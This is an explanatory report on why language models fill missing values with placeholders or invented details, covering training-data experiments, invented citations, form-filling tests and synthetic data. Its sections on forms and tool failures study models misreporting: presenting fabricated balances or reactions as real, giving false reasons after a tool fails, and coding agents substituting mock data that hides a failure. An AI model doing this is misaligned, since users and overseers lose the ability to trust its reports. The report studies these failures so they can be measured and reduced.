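The researchers then retrained an existing report system on the edited text and tested it against reports that a radiologist and two medical students had cleaned by hand. Its similarity scores rose slightly, for example from 0.2292 to 0.2351 on BERTScore, but these scores don't directly count references to earlier scans. The system also assembles its reports from existing reports or sentences rather than writing new text, so it can hardly repeat a phrase that is missing from them. The experiment therefore provides little evidence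 about what a text-generating model learns.

### Training against a bad example

In *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation* (2024), Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues worked on a model that had already learned to write reports, because retraining one from the start is expensive. Its text component was Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They had GPT-4 edit 19,806 reports, changing "Consolidation has worsened", for example, to "Consolidation is present". The model could then be trained to prefer the edited version of each report over the original.

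Direct preference optimisation trains the model on such pairs. For each version, it calculates a gain, which is the log probability of the report under the model in training minus its log probability under the starting model. The penalty for a pair is

−log σ(0.1 × (gain of edited report − gain of original report))

where σ(*x*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−*x*). At the start, both gains are 0 and the penalty is 0.69. If training raises the edited report's log probability by 5 and lowers the original's by 5, the penalty falls to 0.31. Ordinary fine-tuning only makes the edited report more likely, whereas this method also makes the original less likely.

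Most lines are the same in both versions, and the researchers did not want to penalise those, so they tried giving the unchanged lines full weight, half weight or no weight. The table shows automatic counts on 1,383 test cases. For the last column, radiologists checked 33 cases for errors serious enough to affect treatment.

| Further training | Lines citing earlier scans, per report | Reports citing one | Reports with a serious error, of 33 |
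|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 51.6% | 21 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on edited reports | 1.28 | 56.0% | 20 |
| Preference training, full weight | 0.42 | 27.4% | 21 |
| Preference training, half weight | 0.28 | 20.9% | 28 |
| Preference training, no weight | 0.39 | 25.2% | 23 |

Preference training reduced the number of lines that referred to earlier scans by a factor of 3.2 to 4.8. The half-weight setting reduced them most but also produced the most serious errors, although 33 cases are too few to settle which setting is best. The automatic count uses 43 word fragments, including "stable" and "unchanged", so it is much broader than RadTex's search. It tends to overcount references, but its results matched the radiologists' on 135 of 165 reports.

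Banerjee and colleagues conclude that better data alone cannot solve the problem, because ordinary fine-tuning on the edited reports hardly reduced the references to earlier scans. The editing may have been too incomplete to show this. By their own figures, GPT-4 removed only about 60% of the lines that cited earlier scans, and 23,169 remained in the 19,806 reports, or 1.17 per report. A model that imitates those reports would not be expected to write many fewer, and the fine-tuned model wrote 1.28 per report.

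Incomplete editing does less harm in preference training. Even if GPT-4 missed some references, the edited version usually has fewer than the original, so the pair still trains the model to produce fewer. RadTex shows that thorough deletion can work without preference training, at least for the phrases the researchers delete.

### "Lorem ipsum" in Google Translate

Translation systems learn from pairs of texts in two languages. A program that collects these pairs from the web may match a page with text that isn't a translation of it, whereas a radiology report does belong with its X-ray.

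In 2014, Google Translate translated "lorem ipsum" as "China", the capitalized "Lorem Ipsum" as "NATO", and "consectetur Sit Sit Dolor" as "Russia May Be Suffering", according to Krebs on Security (2014), a blog by the journalist Brian Krebs. A researcher who uses the name Kraeh3n noticed these translations while proofreading a document that contained the filler text, and suspected that someone had manipulated the system to send hidden messages.

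A Google spokesman said a bug had aligned the Latin boilerplate with unrelated English text. At the time, the translation system learned from statistical patterns in documents that people had already translated. It had few real Latin translations to learn from, so a common piece of mock Latin could have a large influence.

Todd Vierling, a reader of the blog, suggested that the wrong pairs might have come from multilingual websites whose owners never filled in some of the translations, so the sites showed "lorem ipsum" in their place. A crawler would find two versions of the same page, guess that one was in Latin, and treat the pair as a translation. Vierling had often seen the filler on Chinese websites, which could explain the references to China.

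Nobody outside Google could check the training data to confirm that wrongly paired pages were the cause, but other readers' comments support that explanation. After Google stopped translating "lorem" into English on 16 August, these readers found that the system still translated "internet" and "NATO" into Latin as "Lorem ipsum". Wrongly paired pages would cause errors in both directions, so fixing only Latin-to-English translation would leave the English-to-Latin errors in place.

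### Adding wrong translations on purpose

Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, tested what such pairs do to a translation model. They started with 160,000 good pairs of German and English sentences and added 21,000 wrong ones, or about 12% of the total. They did this in four ways, where the source is the sentence to translate and the target is its supposed translation:

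- **All different:** 21,000 sources, each with its own unrelated target.
- **Repeated target:** 21 targets, each repeated 1,000 times with a different source each time.
- **Repeated source:** 21 sources, each repeated 1,000 times with a different target each time.
- **Repeated pair:** 21 wrong pairs, each repeated 1,000 times.

An unfilled web page can produce two of these patterns. If "lorem ipsum" stands in for the Latin version of many English pages, it is a repeated source for a system that translates from Latin and a repeated target for one that translates into Latin. Subtitle credits are also repeated targets, because Whisper's training data pairs them with many different sounds.

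The researchers trained a 42-million-parameter model on each mixture, once in each direction, and another on the good pairs alone. They measured general quality by BLEU score on a standard test. BLEU rates overlap with a human translation from 0 to 100. They then had each model translate 21 further sentences and checked the results by hand. The table converts their percentages into numbers of sentences, with German to English before the slash and English to German after it. Unrelated outputs include those that loop (repeat the same words) or exactly copy a target from the training data.

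| Added pairs | BLEU | Unrelated | Looping | Copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.65 / 28.33 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| All different | 33.75 / 28.61 | 7 / 3 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Repeated target | 33.26 / 27.93 | 9 / 2 | 1 / 0 | 8 / 2 |
| Repeated source | 34.03 / 28.67 | not given | 16 / 10 | 0 / 0 |
| Repeated pair | 33.89 / 28.54 | not given | not given | not given |

The repeated targets most resemble a template that appears on many unrelated pages. When translating from German to English, the model copied a repeated target in eight of the nine outputs that were unrelated to their source sentences. For a German sentence about an unpleasant situation to avoid in future, it wrote that a football player "had never experienced a victory like this". That German sentence was not in the training data, so the model had learned to produce a stock sentence for unfamiliar input rather than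 memorised a wrong pair.

Repeated sources, by contrast, led the model to respond to most of the 21 test sentences with loops of common words. It had seen these sentences 1,000 times with conflicting translations. With repeated pairs, it learned the wrong translation of all 21 sentences perfectly, and its BLEU score on other sentences did not suffer. This fits the biography experiments, where repeated junk about a few people did little harm to other knowledge.

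BLEU barely changed in any of the tests, and three of the four mixtures scored slightly higher than the good pairs alone. A developer who relied on the standard test would therefore miss the problem. The repeated targets lowered the score by only about 0.4 points in each direction.

This is good causal evidence because the researchers knew exactly which pairs they had added, but the test used only 21 sentences. A difference of nine unrelated outputs to none is unlikely to be chance, though the two from English to German easily could be. The test design also made the effect more likely to appear, because the wrong pairs and the test sentences came from one collection and the good pairs from another. The model had therefore seen sentences of that kind only with wrong translations, whereas a web corpus would normally contain good translations of similar sentences too.

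Raunak and colleagues also found that errors can multiply when a model's translations become training data for another model.

### Financial summaries with stock figures

The translation model copied whole sentences, but a model can also keep a template's wording and put a number in its slot. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (Li and Liu, 2026) reports this in Mistral 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Li and Liu fine-tuned it on about 1,000 synthetic examples of financial writing tasks, such as summarising a report. They then had the original and tuned models summarise 240 short texts, half of which contained no amounts of money.

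The tuned model wrote "operating cash flow of USD" in 97% of its summaries, and the original model never did. One text contained only the statement that a company's data centre revenue had risen by 142% because of demand for its chips. The original model repeated this correctly. The tuned model reported revenue of USD 1.3 billion, growth of 13% and operating cash flow of USD 1038 million, none of which was in the text.

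Li and Liu also trained a version on the 1,000 writing examples, plus 500 finance questions and answers and 2,000 calculation exercises. They doubted the common assumption that practice with numbers reduces a model's numerical errors. This version used the cash-flow phrase a little less often, but with different figures. The table gives the share of summaries that contained the phrase and four of the stock amounts, in US dollars.

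| Model | Cash-flow phrase | 138 million | 1,011 million | 1,033 million | 3.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Writing tasks only | 97% | 18% | 0% | 28% | 37% |
| With questions and calculations | 80% | 27% | 50% | 0% | 2% |

The stock phrase was sometimes true. For synthetic texts that included amounts of money, every summary by the model tuned on writing tasks contained one of the stock phrases, but 41% had no invented amount, presumably because the figures came from the text. On texts without amounts, the same model invented one 96.7% of the time, compared with 0.8% for the original model.

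In the tables, 82.5% of summaries across all 240 texts contain invented amounts after tuning on the writing tasks, and 90.8% do after tuning on the larger mixture. The abstract gives 98% for the larger mixture. The figure for the original model varies between 5.4% and 5.8%, and the detailed counts imply 6.3%. Most of the original model's cases were false alarms, in which it had correctly repeated an amount from the text. The inconsistencies are careless, but they are much smaller than the difference between the original and tuned models.

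The larger mixture had 3,500 examples instead of 1,000, so the extra examples might have caused its higher rate of invented amounts. To test this, Li and Liu trained another model on 3,500 examples of the writing tasks alone. This model invented amounts in 64.6% of summaries, and they conclude that the calculation exercises, not the extra examples, made the problem worse.

Repetition weakens this control. The model trained on 3,500 writing tasks often repeated one sentence until it reached the length limit, and did so in all 27 synthetic cases that the researchers describe. A summary that repeats one correct sentence has little room for an invented amount. Li and Liu acknowledge that this lowers the 64.6% figure, but they say that it doesn't affect the 26.2-point gap between that figure and the larger mixture's. The gap must also be affected, because it is calculated from the lowered figure.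 The experiment also did not separate the calculation exercises from the questions and answers.

It is also unclear where the amounts came from. Li and Liu describe them as memorised but leave tracing them to the training examples for future work. The model might have copied "USD 3.3 billion" from a frequent example. Because it always chose the most likely next token, it could also have repeatedly built the same number from likely digits, even if that number was never in its training data. Li and Liu have published the scripts that generated the synthetic examples, so others could search for the amounts.

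The comparison with the original model shows that fine-tuning on 1,000 examples caused the habit, but not which feature of the examples was responsible. A useful follow-up would keep the wording but include examples in which the text gives no cash flow and the summary leaves it out.

### Correcting mismatched tables

That follow-up would teach a model to leave out a fact that the input does not contain. An older experiment on restaurant descriptions came close to this by making every training example consistent. *Semantic Noise Matters for Neural Natural Language Generation* (Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser, 2019) used a collection of sentences that crowd-workers had written from short tables of facts, such as a coffee shop's name, price range, customer rating and area. The workers sometimes left facts out, changed them or added their own. One table placed a coffee shop called Cotto by the riverside,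 but the worker wrote that it was in the city centre.

The researchers did not rewrite the sentences. They used a program to read the facts in each sentence and changed the table to match, so Cotto's area became "city centre". They then trained the same models on the original and the corrected pairs and measured

error rate = (added facts + missing facts + wrong values) ÷ facts in the table

Training on corrected data reduced the error rate of a model called TGen from 4.27% to 0.12% on the original test set. TGen writes several candidate sentences and picks the one that seems to match the table best. Without that selection step, correcting the data reduced the error rate from 15.94% to 0.97%. With uncorrected data, adding the selection step reduced it only from 15.94% to 4.27%, so correcting the data helped more.

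Most of the errors were omissions, so this is mainly evidence that models learn to leave facts out. In a manual check of 100 outputs from the model trained on the original data, Dušek and colleagues found 22 missing facts and no added ones. To see which corrections mattered, they also corrected only the omissions or only the additions. The table gives TGen's errors on a corrected version of the test set, as percentages of the facts in the tables, averaged over five training runs.

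| Corrections to the training data | Added | Missing | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40% | 3.59% | 0.07% | 4.05% |
| Omissions only | 0.37% | 1.40% | 0.09% | 1.86% |
| Additions only | 0.05% | 3.23% | 0.01% | 3.29% |
| Both | 0.07% | 0.72% | 0.08% | 0.87% |

The researchers emphasise that correcting omissions lowered the total most, but the results for added facts are more relevant to invented records. Correcting additions in the training data cut the model's own additions from 0.40% to 0.05%, while correcting omissions hardly changed them. Each kind of mistake in the output seems to come mostly from the same kind of mistake in the training data. However, the numbers are small, and the pattern is less clear on the original test set.

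Correcting the data helped an alternative system, SC-LSTM, only a little. Its error rate on the original test set fell from 31.51% to 29.37%, and it added slightly more facts than before. The researchers suspect that its design suited the restaurant data poorly.

### How far the results carry

In each of these fields, the training data paired inputs with complete answers that the inputs did not fully support. The X-ray did not show the earlier scan, the German sentence was unrelated to its English partner, and the table did not list a city-centre location for Cotto. A model can lower its penalty on such an example only by learning which answers are common. Li and Liu did not check their training examples for this mismatch, but the examples gave the model no explicit signal about when to leave a number out.

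The experiments apply better to fine-tuning than to pretraining on web pages. In fine-tuning, developers give the model a question or document and a finished answer, whereas a web page usually has no separate input that should contain its facts. A model that predicts the text of a specimen invoice learns the format and perhaps the values, but it is not being asked to describe a particular customer.

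The models were also small or specialised, with 7 billion parameters at most, and the problem text made up a large share of their data. Comparison words occurred in 76.3% of the X-ray reports, about 12% of the translation pairs were wrong, and up to 40% of the restaurant examples had missing or added facts. By contrast, masks for personal data are rare in Dolma's web pages. The experiments resemble tuning a model on a few thousand completed forms much more than training a large model on a web crawl.

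## What deployed models write when a value is missing

Outsiders usually see only the text a deployed model wrote. They rarely know what the user asked for, and often don't know which model was used. They have still collected many texts for which the model lacked a name, a date or a web address. Some have a visible gap, while others have an invented value that looks real.

### Unfilled slots in published text

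GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, checked the references in 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2025. Its program flags references it cannot find online, and a person then decides whether each one is invented or just obscure. Shmatko, Adam and colleagues list 100 invented references from 53 papers in *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*. Two of them, both in a paper on simulated cities for robots, give the authors as "Firstname Lastname and Others". Another gives them as "Author Song and AnotherAuthor Zhang". Three more, all from one paper, have XXXX in place of the last digits of a preprint number.

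*Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) sorted the same list by type of error and found placeholders in six of the 100 references. Most of the others have a complete set of invented or mismatched details. Some of these details look like sample text, such as the author names "John Doe and Jane Smith" in one reference, "John Smith and Jane Doe" in another, and a starting page of 1234 for two unrelated articles.

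Models probably write visible placeholders more often than this list suggests, because an author who notices "Firstname Lastname" while proofreading will fix it. A person may also have typed some of the six. Both "Firstname Lastname" titles resemble real papers, and one ends with a note that the web address is "to be updated", which an author in a hurry might write.

Two of the invented references were in the paper by Shaib and colleagues on sentence patterns that trigger answers. One cites an *International Journal of Financial Technology*, which does not exist. The invented references don't affect the paper's experiments, but they show that people who study these errors can miss them too.

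The 53 papers are about 1% of those checked. The true share is probably higher, since Shmatko and colleagues say they found hundreds of invented references and list only 100. For *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) used a program that looks up references in several databases and then searches the web for any it cannot find. They counted a reference only if the work does not exist or its list of authors is substantially wrong. By this measure, roughly one in 20 NeurIPS papers from 2025 contains at least two likely invented references.

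Automatic checks also raise false alarms. In a sample of 300 papers submitted to another conference, ICLR 2026, GPTZero flagged 90, and people confirmed an invented reference in 50 of them. GPTZero has a commercial interest in finding such errors, but ACL, the main association for computational linguistics, also found over 100 accepted papers that cited nonexistent literature during final checks for its 2026 conference.

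Wikipedia's *Signs of AI writing*, a guide to recognising chatbot text, collects similar examples in a section on slots that users forgot to fill. A March 2025 complaint about misinformation contains "[Entertainer's Name]" instead of the person's name. Some citations give "2025-XX-XX" as the access date, and the guide provides a search pattern that editors can use to find these dates.

"[Your Name]" in a draft letter is sensible, because the model doesn't know the name and the user can see what to add. Some placeholders in citations are harder to excuse. One citation, added in December 2025 to an article about the politician Dmitry Kuznetsov, has INSERT_SOURCE_URL_30 as its web address and SOURCE_PUBLISHER as its publisher. It also gives an exact date on which someone supposedly read the page.

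A model can also say that information is missing and then guess. In one edit from 2025, a chatbot wrote that there was little information about the wildlife of Studniční hora, a Czech mountain, and then described what the mountain "likely supports". The guide describes this as common among chatbots in 2024 and 2025. It reports that since mid-2026 they have more often added warnings about how far a source can be trusted. Editors observed both habits in text they already suspected was AI-generated, so their observations cannot show how often chatbots do either.

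### Invented experts and stock names

In June 2026, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, reported that a site called News-USA Today had quoted five nonexistent EFF experts in two months: Sarah Chen, Javier Morales, Caitlin Chin, Emma Rodriguez and Mikko Kopponen. EFF got no answer from the site's listed contacts. The site then published an article quoting EFF's executive director, Jared Cohen, who doesn't exist either. In an earlier post, EFF described an *Arabian Post* article that included an invented privacy advocate, Linh Nguyen. The *Arabian Post* removed the article after EFF complained.

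EFF knows who works for it, so this is conclusive evidence that the people are invented. The evidence that a language model invented them is weaker, because EFF only suspects AI and the site never explained how it produces its articles.

If a model wrote the articles, it probably made up a name each time it needed an expert, because a memorised name would have recurred. The names might still be defaults in a looser sense, since models reuse the same few names when the request doesn't call for a particular one.

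The best measurements of this habit come from fiction. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) examined about 20,000 stories written by several models. "Elias" appeared in 26.5% of them, "Mara" in 16.7% and "Elara" in 13.1%. Over half of the stories mentioned a lighthouse. Preferences varied by model, but nearly every model used nearly all the common names, so a name like Elias is poor evidence of which model wrote a text.

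Instructions can reduce how often models repeat certain character names, but the effect varies by model. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) found that the most repetitive models used their most common names 30 to 75 times per 200 stories. A strict instruction made familiar names such as Elara rare in a set of speculative stories, but Google's Gemma 3 27B used "Hemlock" 44 times in 200 stories.

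Stories need invented names, unlike news reports, which need the name of the person who spoke. The fiction results therefore show only that models favour certain names when they have to supply one. Those preferences could come from novels, sample records or later training.

### Forms with no room for a blank

Many businesses use models to fill in forms, for example by extracting a customer's complaint from a support ticket. Usman's PhantomFill experiment tested 12 other models besides GPT-5.5, which invented a public reaction whenever the form required one. The table shows how often each model invented a reaction to the post whose replies were missing. Most figures come from 40 trials.

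| Model | Prose | Form with "insufficient evidence" option | Form without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65% | 92% | 100% |
| Phi-4 14B | 92% | 98% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Five other open models | 95–100% | 100% | 100% |

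Usman concludes that the form itself causes models to invent a reaction. This is convincing for GPT-5.5 but not for most of the other models, which usually invented one in prose too, where they could easily have said that there were no replies. Sonnet did slightly better with a form than without one. Haiku scored 0% in the last column because it refused to fill in the form and explained why in prose. This is honest, but it would break a program that expects a completed form.

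The type of field also matters. In a second test, Usman gave the models support tickets for phone calls that nobody had transcribed. With a required form, GPT-5.5 chose a mood for the customer in all 20 trials because it had to pick from a fixed list. The field for a customer quotation accepted any text, so the model never invented one and wrote that no quote was available. A developer could therefore prevent many of GPT-5.5's inventions by adding "unknown" to every fixed list.

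That remedy would help less with the open models. Usman tested five of them with software that allows only output that fits the form, with "insufficient evidence" among the permitted values. The models could produce this phrase but rarely did so where it was needed. In about 200 trials, they never used it for the public's mood and used it only 12 times for the level of controversy.

The three Claude models invented nothing about the untranscribed calls, in prose or in either form, although Sonnet had invented a public reaction in at least 90% of trials. Usman suggests that training discourages inventing quotes from an individual more than it discourages inventing a crowd's reaction. The ticket form also requires an exact quotation, which makes the invention more obvious. Either way, a single rate of invention is not enough to predict how a model will handle a different form.

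These tests date from July 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released newer models since, so the results for GPT-5.5 and the Claude models may not match the rates of current models.

Tests of document extraction increasingly include explicit scores for how models handle missing values. *ExtractBench* (February 2026) counts a value as a hallucination if the correct answer is null, and counts omitting a value that is in the document as a separate error. A different benchmark with the same name, *ExtractBench* (July 2026), gives credit for a correct null and penalises an invented value.

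Under the July rules, a model can sometimes expect a higher score from leaving a field blank than from guessing. For example, if there is a 30% chance that an invoice has no delivery date, and the most likely date has a 20% chance of being correct, null is more likely to earn credit. This is an improvement on tests that give no credit for "I don't know". But if the invoice does contain a date, the rules penalize a wrong one no more than a null, so they still don't reflect how much trouble a false delivery date can cause.

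A developer can also look for invented values by querying a model twice. *Beyond Logprobs* (2026) describes a system in which one request asks for the value of each field and another asks for whatever relevant values the model finds in the document. If only the first request produces a value, the system treats it as less reliable. The paper attributes such values to "completion pressure", because the first request has a slot to fill for every field. This explanation is plausible and agrees with GPT-5.5's results, but the two requests also ask the model to look for different things.

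### Tools that return nothing

Models increasingly work as agents, calling other programs, known as tools, to look things up or take actions. A tool may need a value that the user never gave. *Benchmarking Failures in Tool-Augmented Language Models* (2025) tests this with 599 requests from which the researchers had removed a necessary detail. For example, "What is the weather in Pittsburgh?" becomes "What is the weather?" A good agent would ask for the place before calling the weather tool.

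A tool can also fail to return the value an agent needs. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked for details that the model could get only from a tool, such as a bank balance or a patient's latest blood test, and rigged every tool to return something unusable. Their main results cover 688 requests to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model. In the table, "misleading" means that the model presented a value without a warning or gave a false reason for having none. The standard prompt told the model to base its answer on the value the tool returned, and the neutral prompt omitted this instruction.

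| What the tool returned | Misleading, standard prompt | Misleading, neutral prompt |
|---|---|---|
| "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | 45.3% | 30.2% |
| Unreadable characters | 23.3% | 16.3% |
| Outdated or unavailable value | 18.6% | 7.0% |
| Data without the necessary field | 14.0% | 11.6% |
| No data | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Data cut off before the value | 3.5% | 8.1% |
| Server error | 0% | 1.2% |
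| Time-out | 0% | 1.2% |
| All requests | 14.1% | 10.2% |

The model almost always reported a failure when the tool reported one. It did much worse when the tool reported success but returned nothing usable, and worst when a placeholder appeared where the answer should have been.

Sethi and colleagues' 14.1% counts both values the model made up and bad tool output it repeated, such as "The current balance is #Zx!!" A customer will realise that this answer is an error, whereas an invented balance of $4,182.30 could cause real harm. The two need separate rates, particularly for the redacted values, where the model could easily copy the placeholder.

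The instructions that developers give an agent also affect the rate. With the standard instructions from CrewAI, a popular framework for building agents, 24.7% of answers were misleading, although the test procedure was slightly different. Three other models also fabricated more often with the standard prompt than with the neutral one, by 17.5 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 15.3 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and 6.2 for its larger gpt-oss-120b. Sethi and colleagues looked at nine agent frameworks, and none included instructions for when a tool fails.

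A short instruction requiring Gemini 2.5 Flash to write "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before its answer cut the model's rate from 14.1% to 0.9%. Telling the model to check the tool's output, without giving it a way to report failure, reduced the rate only to 6.5%. Sethi and colleagues conclude that the improvement came mainly from giving the model a named alternative to answering. The first instruction also listed what counts as a failure, including "a redacted placeholder", which may explain part of the improvement.

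Every tool call in the experiment failed, so a model that always wrote FAILED would have scored perfectly. When researchers trained Whisper on silence, some versions stopped inventing captions but also missed real speech. A developer should check that the model still uses results from successful calls before relying on the instruction.

Coding agents can make this problem worse by writing mock data, which is invented data that stands in for real records. Mock data is useful for testing a sales chart before the database is ready. But if an agent writes a program that shows mock sales whenever it cannot reach the database, neither a person nor another model can tell from the chart that anything went wrong. Sethi and colleagues did not test programming, so their rates are little evidence of how often agents do this. Their results do suggest letting the program return an error as a simple precaution.

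### Tracing an output to its cause

A reference by "Firstname Lastname" looks like something a model copied from a sample in its training data. It could also result from training that rewards an answer over a blank, or from a reference format that requires an author. These explanations are compatible, since the training data could supply the words while the reward or the format leads the model to fill in the author field.

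Researchers can test the first explanation by searching the corpus. OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, finds passages in the training data of the institute's Olmo models that match their output word for word. If a phrase such as INSERT_SOURCE_URL_30 never occurs in the data, the model must have assembled it, perhaps from similar labels. Finding the phrase is less informative, because a model can write a common phrase such as "John Doe" without copying it from any particular page. Ravichander and colleagues' search for nonexistent software packages had this weakness.

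Comparing how often a placeholder appears in the training data with how often a model writes it would help explain why the model uses it. Suppose that "John Doe" is the author of 0.02% of references in a corpus, but a model gives that name in 2% of the references it writes. Copying authors in proportion to their frequency could not explain a hundredfold difference. The model might have learned to use the name when it can't produce the real author's name, or later training might have made the name more likely. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by running the same test before and after the later training.

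The NeurIPS references can't be tested this way because nobody has published which models or prompts produced them. One of them, to an invented paper called "Neuralrgb-d", appears in a NeurIPS paper on mapping spaces from camera images in changing light. Ansari found the same reference in the first version of a preprint, *NFL-BA* (2024), which is an earlier version of the same paper. Ansari concluded that a model had probably learned the reference from the preprint during training, but the authors most likely carried the mistake over from their own draft, so the case provides no evidence about training data.

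Researchers can test the second explanation by comparing a model before and after a particular stage of training, as Li and Liu did with financial summaries. *DiaTool-DPO* (2025) does this for tool calls. In one example, a tool requires a minimum and a maximum, but the user gives only the minimum. The model calls the tool anyway after ordinary fine-tuning, but asks for the maximum after further training on pairs of better and worse conversations. Training can therefore change whether a model asks for a missing value, but a few chosen examples don't show how often this happens or why the model didn't ask at first.

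Usman argues that the differences between Claude models must come from training, because Haiku and Opus mostly refused to fill in the required form, while Sonnet filled it in. That may be right, but the three models could differ in size, pretraining data and later training, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of any one of these.

Allowing an empty field tests the third explanation, and Usman's results clearly support it only for GPT-5.5. Even for that model, the format explains when a value is invented but not where the value comes from.

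Researchers could test all three together with an open model such as Olmo. They could train two copies, replacing "Firstname Lastname" in one copy's data with an equally meaningless phrase. They could then fine-tune one version of each copy to leave unknown authors blank and another to always name someone, and ask all four models for references with and without permission to omit the author. If the wording comes from the corpus, the replacement phrase should appear in the output of the models trained on it. Comparing the fine-tuned versions and the two kinds of request would show how much fine-tuning and the format affect whether a model writes a placeholder at all.

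## How templates spread through synthetic data

Developers often train one model, the student, on text written by another, the teacher. They may want a small model that imitates a large one, or need more text than the web provides. The student can pick up a placeholder or stock phrase from the teacher's text without training on the web pages it came from.

### From prompt to student

A developer starts with a prompt template, an instruction with a slot for a document or topic. A program fills the slot, up to billions of times, and sends each finished prompt to the teacher model. Another program filters the answers, and the student model trains on what remains, usually mixed with ordinary web text.

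The prompt itself can add fixed wording to synthetic data. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) printed the prompts they compared for rewriting web pages. One, which NVIDIA had used earlier, has a slot marked [TEXT] for the page and an instruction for the teacher model to begin its answer with "Here is a paraphrased version:". Unless a program deletes that line, every document in the resulting corpus should open with the same five words.

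A prompt can also require something that the page cannot supply. One of the prompts requires a mathematical word problem with a worked solution, and has no option for the teacher to reply that the page is unsuitable. In a printed sample, the page is about the architect Paul Revere Williams. The teacher wrote a question about who he was and summarised his career under the label "Solution". This broke the instruction but probably did less harm than invented arithmetic would have. In another sample, the teacher had to put information about heart monitors into a table. It wrote that the answer "provides a table for easy reference", but the answer contains no table.

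The source page may contain a made-up sample record, such as the XYZ Doohickey Company on WordPress's sample page. One prompt calls for a list of questions and answers that "works as a standalone document". Given the WordPress page, a teacher model could write a question about when the company was founded, with the answer "1971", and leave out the explanation that the company is only an example. Several of NVIDIA's prompts forbid adding facts, but that would not prevent this error, because the date is on the page.

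The teacher model adds its own patterns to the data, such as naming story characters Elara. A filter can easily find a leftover [TEXT], but a stock name or an invented figure looks like any other.

### Alpaca's missing articles

In 2023, Stanford researchers used OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to write an early instruction set of 52,000 examples, which trained a model called Alpaca to follow instructions. They asked for 20 tasks at a time, which helped keep the cost under $500. Each example has an instruction and an answer, and about 40% also have an input, such as an article to summarise, according to a copy of the project's notes on ecosyste.ms. The researchers did not supply real text for these inputs.

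The teacher also wrote the inputs, and it could not attach a real article or picture. The *Dataset Card for Alpaca-Cleaned*, which accompanies a corrected version, reports that many instructions referred to data on the internet and that the teacher invented an answer. One task asks for a headline for a recent news article, but its input is a made-up address at example.com. The answer is a headline about NASA launching a mission to Mars. Another task asks for the name of a shape, with the words "Picture Attached" where the picture should be, and the answer is "Triangle". These examples train a student to answer when it should ask for the missing article or picture.

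Other defects came from the format. Some outputs were empty, and some inputs that should have been blank contained a marker such as "No input". One answer about investing in stocks continues into "18. Instruction:" and a complete exercise about nouns. The card does not explain this, but the teacher was asked for 20 tasks at once, and the program that split its reply probably missed a boundary between tasks.

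Gene Ruebsamen, a machine learning engineer, opened the repository for the corrected version on 21 March 2023, according to ecosyste.ms' *awesome-llama*. The list of defects is useful history, but it does not show how much the defects changed the models trained on the data.

### Repeated openings

Developers now make synthetic corpora many thousands of times larger than Alpaca, mostly by having a teacher rewrite web pages. Niklaus and colleagues compared six teachers with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, looking at the first ten characters of 10,000 maths problems from each. They also trained students with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens, half of them synthetic. The last column shows the students' average score on 12 tests, averaged over four formats (maths problems, tables, tutorials and lists of questions). A student trained only on DCLM, a filtered web corpus, scored 13.77.

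| Teacher | Different openings | Answers with the most common opening | Students' average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 1,897 | 3,235 | 16.55 |
| Gemma 3 | 1,857 | 3,559 | 14.72 |
| Granite 3 | 1,627 | 1,152 | 14.87 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1,041 | 2,481 | 14.79 |
| Falcon 3 | 476 | 3,733 | 15.54 |
| Qwen 3 | 40 | 7,619 | 14.49 |

Qwen 3 followed the instructions best. Only 0.1% of its answers contained no digits, compared with 23% of SmolLM2's, and 79% of its equations were correct, against 57% of SmolLM2's. Yet the models trained on its output scored lowest. Niklaus and colleagues attribute this to "template collapse", in which a very consistent teacher model produces such uniform text that the student model soon has little left to learn from it.

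The table supports this only weakly. Gemma 3 wrote nearly as many different openings as SmolLM2, but its students scored almost two points lower, while Falcon 3's students came second despite only 476 openings. The openings are also only ten characters long, which is barely enough for a heading. Qwen's most common opening was the label "Problem:", which is a reasonable way to start a maths problem and reveals little about the text that follows. In a broader comparison, format consistency and student scores had a correlation of −0.29, which is statistically clear but weak.

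Niklaus and colleagues also give another explanation for SmolLM2's success. Its developers had trained it on rewriting tasks, so it may simply be better at this job. Researchers could isolate the effect of repetition by taking one teacher's output and varying only the openings.

Uniformity may do more harm in longer training runs. *BeyondWeb* (2025), from the data company DatologyAI, reports that varied synthetic text becomes critical as training approaches a trillion tokens, because student models otherwise gain less and less from additional text. Niklaus and colleagues used about a fiftieth as much text in their comparison, so their training runs may have been too short to show the full harm.

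### Templates as grammar

Counting identical openings misses sentences that share a structure but use different words. In *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024) therefore replaced each word with its part of speech and looked for recurring sequences. Their templates are looser than the fixed wordings described so far, because every word can change.

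Take four short texts:

- The old mill stood near the river
- A small shop opened beside the station
- This famous bridge collapsed during a storm
- Nobody knew why it closed so early

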